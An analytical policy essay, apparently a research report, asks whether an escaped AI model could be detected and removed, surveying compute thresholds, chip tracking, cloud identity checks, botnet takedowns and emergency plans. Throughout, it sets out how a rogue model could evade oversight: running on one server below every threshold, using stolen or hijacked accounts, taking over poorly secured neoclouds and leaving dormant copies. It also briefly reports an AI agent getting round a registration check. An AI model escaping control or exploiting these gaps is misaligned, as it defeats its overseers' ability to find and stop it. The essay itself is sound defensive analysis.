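Developers may try to avoid a reporting threshold by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the banking term for splitting a large deposit so that no single payment has to be reported. A developer could run the pieces one after another or at the same time, using different accounts or cloud companies, or disguise training as something else, such as weather forecasting.

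Their proposed detector works in two steps. The first checks each job's total operations, operations per second, and traffic between servers against limits. It classifies a job above all three limits as training and a job above only one or two as possible training, and it ignores the rest. A training run can be split into smaller jobs, so the limit on total operations has to be well below the legal threshold. For a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, they suggest a limit of 10²⁴.

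The second step adds up each customer's suspicious jobs. It combines jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the combined total or speed is too high, somebody inspects the customer. Several cloud companies could do this together only if they shared their records or sent them to a central body.

The best argument for the detector is that a developer can disguise a training run only by adding activity, such as extra internet traffic. The run still needs all its calculations, so the limits keep working however odd the job looks, as long as nobody can train a leading model while staying below them.

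Seferis and Fist support this with reasoning but did not test the detector on real jobs. They note that the public data on cloud workloads doesn't represent the training of leading models. The detector adds up jobs by customer, so it depends on the identity checks to link accounts that belong to the same customer.

They say it could fail if training is spread over separate sites that hardly communicate. In experiments they cite from 2023 and 2024, four sites with eight processors each trained models of up to a billion parameters while exchanging about 500 times less data than usual. They doubt this would work for leading models, because even a thousandth of the normal traffic would be easy to see. Their doubt is reasonable for very large models, but training a successor small enough for a gaming computer would produce much less traffic.

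The 27-billion-parameter successor described earlier needs about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the first step, with its threshold of 10²⁴, would flag it. But that total is only about one-fortieth of the second step's threshold, so an inspection would depend on the limit on speed. Seferis and Fist give no number for this limit, but they say it should be low enough that training a leading model takes at least three or four years, by which time competitors will have overtaken that model.

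Such a delay matters a great deal to a company that wants to lead the market. It would also hinder an escaped model trying to keep up, but not one that kept running unchanged.

### Where are the chips?

Chip makers and governments can also track the hardware. The most developed proposal is to check a chip's location by timing its response to a signal from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than one millisecond, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the location further.

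*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers this the most practical method if inspectors follow up on suspicious results. It concludes that location checks would produce useful leads on chip smugglers at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but that their shortcomings have had too little attention. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing CSET, gives the best accuracy as about 20 miles, or about a third of a millisecond, which isn't enough to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

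Nvidia already has a system of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, which covers more than 100,000 processors. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses server telemetry as well as signal delays. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the system. It gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News.

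A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would go further and require a security mechanism on advanced chips that leave the United States. The version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose between several mechanisms, including location signals and inspections, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Rehman objects that the bill gives the department up to a year and asks only for "periodic" inspections, which might give owners time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. She says she has no legal training, but the text she quotes supports both points. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill, so they were not yet law (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

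These measures would do little to find an escaped model. Location checks track chips, but an escaped model moves from one chip to another without moving the hardware. A hijacked server in Singapore would still correctly report that it was in Singapore. The bill also covers only chips in foreign countries, so it would not apply to a server that a model rented in Virginia.

Another hardware mechanism, attestation, could reveal more. A chip produces a signed statement about itself that others can check. Nvidia's current version supports claims about a chip's identity and location, and Voltgrid News says it works only on Nvidia's two newest generations of processors. Heim and others proposed attesting to facts about the computing job, such as its code and data, without showing the code or data to the cloud company. Seferis and Fist report that the group thought this would take two to four years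 to build into chips and servers. It might let a customer prove that it was running a model it was allowed to have. But chips already in use would presumably lack the feature, and many will be able to run a capable model for years.

### The November 2026 rule

The strictest measure now in force is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which dates from 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for chips in any data centre that supplies a lot of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. This closes most of a gap that let Chinese companies rent Nvidia's best chips in other countries, even though they could not freely buy them.

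The limit is 12 million points of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-processor servers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit also applies to several data centres together if they work as one. Data centres that were already above it have 90 days to get a licence.

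Unlike the training thresholds, this rule covers inference, because it counts the processors a customer can use, whatever the customer does with them. It exempts systems that recommend products and posts, and it limits compute only for companies from particular countries. If an escaped model rented through a company registered in Ireland or Texas, the limit would not apply, however much compute the model used.

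The due diligence provision is the part most likely to help. It requires data centres to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. A data centre that takes this seriously has to ask who is behind each company, and a company with no people behind it might struggle to answer. But a data centre worried about the limit will look hardest at its biggest customers.

Nvidia appears to be asking similar questions. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that neoclouds must now name their customers, and say how much capacity each one needs, before they get any chips. Nvidia declined to comment. If the report is right, Nvidia may soon have a customer list covering much of the industry, and it could notice the same unknown firm renting from five providers at once.

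The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced. The repealed parts included an export classification for model weights, the only one of these measures aimed at what an escaping model would copy. The loss matters little here, because an escaping model would copy its weights without applying for an export licence.

### One server against the thresholds

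How far below these limits would an escaped model be? Assume that it runs on one server with eight H100s for a full year without a break. Assume also that each processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the figure used earlier for training. The total is

8 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 10²³ operations

The server would need a thousand years to reach 10²⁶.

| Limit | Source | What it would take one server | Status in early December 2026 |
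|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | US executive order of 2023 | 1,000 years | Revoked in January 2025 |
| 10²⁵ operations | EU AI Act | 100 years | In force, for training |
| 10²⁴ operations in one job | Seferis and Fist's first step | 10 years | Proposal |
| 12 million TPP at one time | November 2026 rule | 94 more servers | In force, for certain countries |

The assumptions favor the defenders, because inference usually uses less of a processor's computing capacity than training does. The processor spends much of its time waiting for the weights to arrive from memory. The real total would probably be lower and the gap wider.

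One server can still do a lot of work in a year. Writing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so with 10²³ operations a trillion-parameter model could write about 50 billion tokens, or some 37 billion words. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many large ones do, could write more.

The first step of Seferis and Fist's detector would also miss the single server on all three measures. Its total and its speed are far too low, and there are no other servers for it to exchange traffic with. Seferis and Fist designed the detector to find the training of leading models. A government could therefore adopt every proposal so far and still have no automatic way to notice an escaped model on one server.

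Growth would change this, because training the 27-billion-parameter successor in three months would take nearly 800 H100s. That is slightly above the 12 million TPP limit, and a small firm renting that many would attract some interest. These measures therefore sharpen the conflict between hiding and growing by making it harder to get from tens of servers to hundreds, but they hardly affect it at smaller scales.

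Lowering the thresholds would create a lot of work for inspectors, because almost all the reports would be false alarms. The processors in Nvidia's tracking system alone would fill 12,500 eight-processor servers. If every server that ran all year triggered a report, an inspector who spent one day on each would need about 50 working years to check them all, and might not find a single escaped model. Seferis and Fist accept many false alarms because only a few companies can afford to train a leading model. That is a good argument for a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but not for one low enough to catch a single server, which tens of thousands of companies can afford.

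One proposal does cover both inference and AI agents. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a workshop with 20 experts, recommends that developers build tools to detect their own agents misusing compute, including for "large amounts of inference". It says the tools must work even when models try to evade them. A developer has a big advantage over a cloud company because it knows which jobs its staff ordered and can investigate the rest.

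But such tools work only on the developer's own machines. They could catch an unsanctioned copy before it left, or the preparations for leaving, but could detect nothing afterwards. They are also mostly optional. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary in February 2026. METR's discovery of unmonitored cloud jobs at Anthropic a few months later suggests that even a safety-minded company had not finished setting up its monitoring.

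### Can an AI agent get through an identity or payment check?

If an operation is too small to detect by volume, the next chance to detect it is when it opens an account. Every model that AISI tested in 2025 failed the identity check, but that result is too old to rely on.

The incidents of 2026 suggest that a check can slow an agent down without stopping it. The Claude model that tried to open a PyPI account never found the phone number it needed, but it registered another way. An account for renting GPUs is harder to get than one for uploading free software, because the rental has to be paid for. At the rental price assumed earlier, a server costs about $17,000 a month, and a card payment can usually be traced to a bank that has checked its customer's identity.

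People often get through such checks with false papers. The North Korean IT workers in Mandiant's figures did, and they often went undetected for months. Employers should be harder to fool than cloud companies, because they see their staff on video and pay them every month, while a cloud company may never speak to a small customer. A capable model might therefore be able to pass a cloud company's checks, perhaps with a person's help.

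An intruder can also avoid the identity check by using a stolen account whose owner has already passed it. The LLMjacking thieves did this, so stricter checks on new customers would not have kept them out. Cloud companies would have to repeat the check when an account appears to have changed hands. The network addresses and device identifiers they already store could show when that happens.

Even an imperfect check works much better if cloud companies tell each other which applicants they refused. Suppose each company turns away 90% of false applicants, and an applicant tries one company after another. If the decisions are independent, the applicant will on average be refused nine times and accepted by the tenth company. Without sharing, the check only delays the applicant, but with sharing, the tenth company has nine warnings. Seferis and Fist want companies to exchange information about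 large jobs, but a list of refused customers might be more useful for detecting a small operation.

### Who is not covered?

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can handle training a leading model, which makes a shared system fairly easy to organise. Many more companies can rent out a single server. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a rating of GPU clouds by the research firm SemiAnalysis, counts 323 providers, up from 209 in the previous edition. SemiAnalysis reviewed 77 of them and gave medals to only 19, though the medals also reward speed, price and support.

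Small providers are attractive targets for a break-in too. Nanos and colleagues quote a September warning by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neoclouds have "limited cybersecurity" and that the next agents to go rogue will try taking one over to run more copies. An intruder that controlled the provider would need no identity or payment, and it might be able to change the records that all these proposals depend on. The provider's customers would probably notice before any regulator did, because machines they had paid for would be slow or missing.

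That is more likely now than a few years ago because GPUs are scarce. Nanos and colleagues write that "GPU supply has gone to zero". When every processor has a paying customer waiting, idle servers are unusual and a missing server immediately costs its owner money. Scarcity also makes renting harder for newcomers. But this describes the market in 2026, and the shortage could end if demand falls.

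Some online marketplaces let people rent spare GPUs directly from their owners. The marketplace may know the accounts on both sides, but it doesn't run the machines, and an individual who rents out a couple of graphics cards from home has no compliance staff. In a fully decentralised market, there may be no company in the middle for a government to regulate.

Privately owned hardware is even harder for outsiders to monitor. A model that hijacked a gaming computer would not appear in any of the records described here. Nor would one running on a university's servers or in a company's own data centre, although the owner could look for it.

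### Objections

Critics object on privacy grounds that governments would learn who is computing what. Proponents answer that cloud companies already collect most of the data for billing and maintenance, and that reports could use a customer number instead of a name. This answer is fairly convincing for training runs, because the total number of operations reveals little about what a model has learned.

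It is much less convincing for inference. As the research on detectors shows, an investigator can't tell from processor load whose model is running. They would have to examine the weights or the output, which may include trade secrets, medical questions or private conversations. Doing this routinely for every small customer would be far more intrusive than anything in these proposals. A rule that allowed such an inspection only after other evidence of an escape would be easier to defend.

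Companies have also objected to the cost and difficulty. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him tracking was feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but they put nothing in writing. Two weeks later, Nvidia decided to require its own tracking system abroad, which makes Foster's account easier to believe, although that system may be less demanding than the bill's requirements.

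A third worry is that strict rules will push customers to providers that don't follow them. The November rule gives some early evidence. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled in about the first two weeks, and that SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may move their training to China. American officials would then know less about that training than they did when it ran on rented chips in Malaysia.

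Supporters of the rule answer that the best chips come from a handful of companies, so a provider that ignores the rules risks losing its supply. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties, including import restrictions. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that some sellers have told neoclouds they will get no GPUs if any of the capacity goes to Chinese firms. Nvidia has also said that it will apply the remote-access rules worldwide, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

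Pressure on the supply of new chips should hinder customers who need thousands of them. But a year on one server costs about $210,000 at the price assumed earlier, about one sixty-thousandth of the business that SemiAnalysis counted. To avoid the companies that follow the rules, an escaped model would need only one provider that doesn't, which could be using chips it bought years ago.

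## Once found, can it be removed?

A cloud company that recognises an escaped model on one of its servers can switch that server off in minutes. Removing the whole operation is much harder, because any copy that survives can make more. Suppose investigators know of a hundred copies and have a 99% chance of removing each one. Their chance of removing all hundred is about 37%. If they miss one and the number of copies doubles every week, there will be more than a hundred again after seven weeks.

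### What responders need

Responders need a list of the affected machines, which they can build from the payments, logins and network traffic of the copies they have already found. They also need legal authority. A cloud company can usually suspend a customer under its contract, but police generally need a court's permission to change anything on a private computer, and that permission doesn't apply in other countries.

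The machines' owners have to cooperate too. A hospital may not be able to wipe a server immediately, and many owners of Conficker-infected computers never removed the infection.

Finally, responders have to confirm that no copies are left, and not detecting one is weak evidence of that. If they think there is a 20% chance that they missed a copy, and they would have a 10% chance of noticing it each month, a year without any sign of it lowers the 20% to about 7%. If the copy is quiet and the monthly chance is only 1%, a year without any sign lowers the 20% to only about 18%.

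In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes containing an AI from neutralising it. Containment cuts the AI off from the data centres, networks or power it needs to act, but the AI may survive. Responders have to neutralise it before they restore those services, or it will be able to act again. He worries that a model could leave dormant copies on ordinary people's devices, to restart once the restrictions end.

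He thinks the best time to act is just after an escape, when even a very capable model still depends on a few identifiable machines. That seems right, but acting then requires somebody to notice the escape almost at once.

### Emotet

Emotet appeared in 2014 as malware for stealing from bank accounts. According to SecurityWeek, it later became a service that installed other criminals' malware, including TrickBot and the Ryuk ransomware. ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET* reports that the FBI identified about 1.6 million computers infected between April 2020 and January 2021.

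Stopping Emotet took more than two years of coordinated police work, according to Schneier's *Police Have Disrupted the Emotet Botnet* (2021). In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of its servers (Eurojust, *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action*, 2021). Infected computers could then no longer fetch updates or new malware, according to Malwarebytes' *Pow! Emotet’s down. Is it out?* Emotet was still on those computers but inert.

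The police then used Emotet's own update system to remove it, which Malwarebytes called a "highly unusual step." German federal police wrote an uninstaller, and police in several countries put it on the captured servers in their own jurisdictions, according to a US Justice Department statement quoted in Tech Newsday's *Emotet Malware Removed Worldwide By Law Enforcement Agencies* (2021). Roughly a million infected computers downloaded it automatically. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that it ran at 1 p.m. on 25 April, by each computer's own clock.

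Emotet was back by mid-November, less than seven months later. Security researchers noticed that computers infected with TrickBot, malware that Emotet had previously delivered, were downloading a new version of Emotet. The uninstaller had left other malware such as TrickBot in place, and somebody evidently still had Emotet's code.

Seizing the servers achieved more than the arrests, because it stopped the whole botnet at once and let police send out the uninstaller. Ukrainian police detained two people, according to Security Magazine's *Emotet malware infrastructure seized after seven years*, but that did not prevent the botnet's return.

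### Operation Endgame

European and North American police have since moved to something closer to regular takedowns. Operation Endgame began in May 2024 with what Eurojust called the largest operation ever against botnets. ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting* says the operation shut down Bumblebee, a tool for installing malware, among others. A seized database also led police to customers of another such tool, SmokeLoader.

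A year later, authorities took down more than 300 servers and obtained arrest warrants for 20 people, according to Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025). Their targets included successor groups that had emerged since the first raids. They also targeted Bumblebee again, according to Securing Industry's *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware*.

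The most recent large round ran from 15 to 19 June 2026 and involved eight countries, listed in Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026). It targeted Amadey, which installs malware, and StealC, which steals passwords. Witts (2026), in *Europol, Microsoft, And Industry Partners Recover 27 Million Stolen Credentials*, adds a third target, SocGholish. According to Breached.company, police took down 326 servers, seized 142 domains, recovered 27 million stolen logins and froze €41 million in cryptocurrency. Microsoft and other companies had used their telemetry to map the network beforehand.

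Much of this depends on criminals needing servers to give orders and somewhere to keep their money. An escaped model might have neither an operator nor a central server.

| Step | What it did against the criminals | Against a model with no operator or central server |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping the network from telemetry | Showed police what to seize | Still useful, if companies know what to look for |
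| Seizing control servers | Stopped Emotet at once | No counterpart, because each copy makes its own decisions |
| Sending out an uninstaller | Removed Emotet from about a million computers | No counterpart, unless the copies accept updates from somewhere |
| Arrests | Caught some operators and customers | Nobody to arrest except human helpers |
| Freezing money | Took €41 million in 2026 | Would hurt a model that pays rent |
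| Recovering stolen logins | Lets owners change their passwords | Would close some of the same ways in |

The two steps that worked best against Emotet have no counterpart for an escaped model, which is why Anthropic's warning about a replicator with no central point to shut off matters so much. Responders would have to deal with each machine separately, which is manageable for ten rented servers at three cloud companies but not for thousands of home computers in fifty countries.

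A real operation might still have a weak point. If its copies shared a payment account, for instance, freezing that account could shut down many of them at once.

### Drastic options

Governments could in theory attack the infrastructure that every copy depends on. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the American policy research organisation RAND, assesses three ways of doing this. It covers only an AI that has spread, or is likely to spread, around the world and that threatens an imminent catastrophe.

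The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land (15 million square kilometres) would take about 150 explosions.

Nobody knows how much damage the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear detonations would do to computers, since ordinary buildings weaken the pulse and data centres may be fairly well shielded. Power grids are more vulnerable, so the attack might hurt people more than the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the attack for a first strike. Vermeer thinks it may be "extremely unlikely" that all the conditions for success could be met.

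Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but it would still disrupt finance, public safety and much else. It would also be very hard, because the internet has more than a thousand exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellite and private links. Vermeer judges that nobody could physically disconnect all of it in time to matter. He considers interfering with the systems that direct internet traffic more feasible, but this would require control over organisations in several countries, and a capable AI might cope without those systems better than people would. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without the internet to coordinate them.

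The third option is to release other AI tools against it. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would spread widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer AI", which would find and delete it. He considers such tools more likely to work than the other options, but they are speculative. A hunter could have far more computing power than the rogue AI, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to use whatever it could find. But a hunter with enough freedom to win might also escape its owners' control and become a second problem.

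Vermeer concludes that none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable, so governments should concentrate on prevention and agree on a response before any crisis. He left local measures out of the study, but notes that cutting power to a group of data centres would probably be better if responders knew where the AI was.

None of this helps against a quiet operation. No government would turn off the internet to remove five copies of a model running a small scam, and doing so would be wrong. Gruetzemacher makes proportionality explicit by sorting responses into three classes. The mildest stays within a single data centre, the next restricts networks or cloud regions, and the most severe shuts down power and other critical infrastructure, which would harm billions of people.

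He points out that the middle class of measures works only if the AI depends on infrastructure that authorities can reach. Copies on consumer devices might not depend on it, and using the most severe class against a few such copies would be absurd. A small, scattered operation could therefore last because any measure strong enough to remove it would do more harm than the operation does.

### Who has a plan?

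China has gone further than other countries in writing plans for AI emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The Strategist, an Australian policy site, adds that Chinese guidelines set out severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response.

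The British government's AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*), but its arrangements for handling them are less clear. Asked in another parliamentary question what mechanisms coordinate preparations for them across government, a technology minister described AISI's research and up to £27 million for alignment projects but named no such mechanism (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, had concluded in September 2025 that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" (Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*).

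RAND has run an exercise in which participants acted as the US president's security advisers during a global cyberattack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that working out who was behind the attack was a key need. The players learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents only in the second round, a week later in game time. A real government might wait longer to find out, since Hugging Face needed OpenAI's help to identify its intruder.

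*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in AI companies' published safety frameworks.

The companies' plans mainly cover what the companies themselves do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents, and Anthropic has published a framework under California law that covers protecting weights and responding to incidents. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) also proposed requiring large developers to report any exfiltration of weights to a government agency within 15 days of discovering it.

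Fifteen days is reasonable for a stolen file that nobody is running, but slow for a model that is spreading. One copy that doubled every two days would become about 180 in that time, and the fifteen days begin only when the developer notices. Anthropic calls society's preparations for loss of control "less mature" than those for biological and cyber threats, and lists infrastructure for shutting down out-of-control systems as a promising direction. That description is fair, because a developer has no power to remove its model from other people's machines and it is unclear who would have that power.

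### Contain it, or live with it?

People who expect that an escaped model can be contained mostly cite its need for hardware. The clearest example is Goedecke's argument that few places could host Mythos. Ngo thought the authorities had many ways of finding a large operation. Gruetzemacher's early window is another example, although he treats it as a narrow opportunity rather than something to count on.

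Those who expect some copies to persist argue that the last one would be hard to find. Leike made this point about backups, and METR made it about hidden clusters of machines. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Gruetzemacher describes a "swarm" of unsophisticated AI agents, spread across cloud servers and consumer devices, that would be very hard to eradicate as a group.

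These arguments are often about different models. A leading model that needs several linked servers is probably removable if defenders find it early. For a model that fits on a gaming computer, it would be unwise to plan on complete removal, given that a million machines still carried Conficker after six years.

Another view is that persistence may be tolerable if the AI can't do much harm. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting critical infrastructure even from an AI far more capable than people. The post points out that such protection would also work against AI controlled by criminals or hostile states. Gruetzemacher likewise wants investment in resilience, such as backup power and secure food supplies, partly because governments would be more willing to shut infrastructure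 down if they knew people could cope.

Hardening is attractive because it doesn't depend on finding every copy. But it would have to keep working as models improved, and protecting power stations would do little for the victims of a small scam.

### When removal deters growth

A discovery costs an escaped model only as many copies as defenders then remove. Suppose an operation grows by a factor *g* between one clean-up and the next, and each clean-up removes a share *r* of the copies. The operation shrinks over time only if

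*g*(1 − *r*) < 1

so defenders have to remove more than 1 − 1/*g* of the copies each time. An operation that doubles every month grows eightfold in three months, so a clean-up every three months would have to remove more than 87.5% of it. If it removed 80%, the operation would still be 60% larger after each round (8 × 0.2 = 1.6). With four months between clean-ups, the growth would be sixteenfold and the necessary share almost 94%.

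A model that expected to lose 80% of its copies would therefore have little reason to stay small. But if it expected the first discovery to end the whole operation, running on a hundred machines would look very risky, because defenders in the earlier example had a 63% chance of finding at least one of them each month.

Speed and completeness also conflict. Suppose defenders know of an operation with 100 copies and could either remove 80% of them today, or spend four weeks mapping the operation and then remove 95%. If the operation doubles every four weeks, acting today leaves 20 copies, which grow to 40 by the end of the four weeks, while waiting leaves 10 out of 200. If it doubles every week, the 20 copies grow to 320, while waiting leaves 80 out of 1,600. Waiting leaves fewer copies in both cases, but it lets the faster-growing operation reach 1,600 copies before defenders remove any.

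A hasty clean-up also carries the risk that the surviving copies may learn what gave the others away. Gruetzemacher raises this danger for a model that returns after a failed attempt to break free. Defenders therefore gain more from waiting when an operation is careful and slow-growing than when it is fast. The police who spent two years preparing to seize Emotet's servers were able to wait because they expected to stop nearly all of the operation at once.
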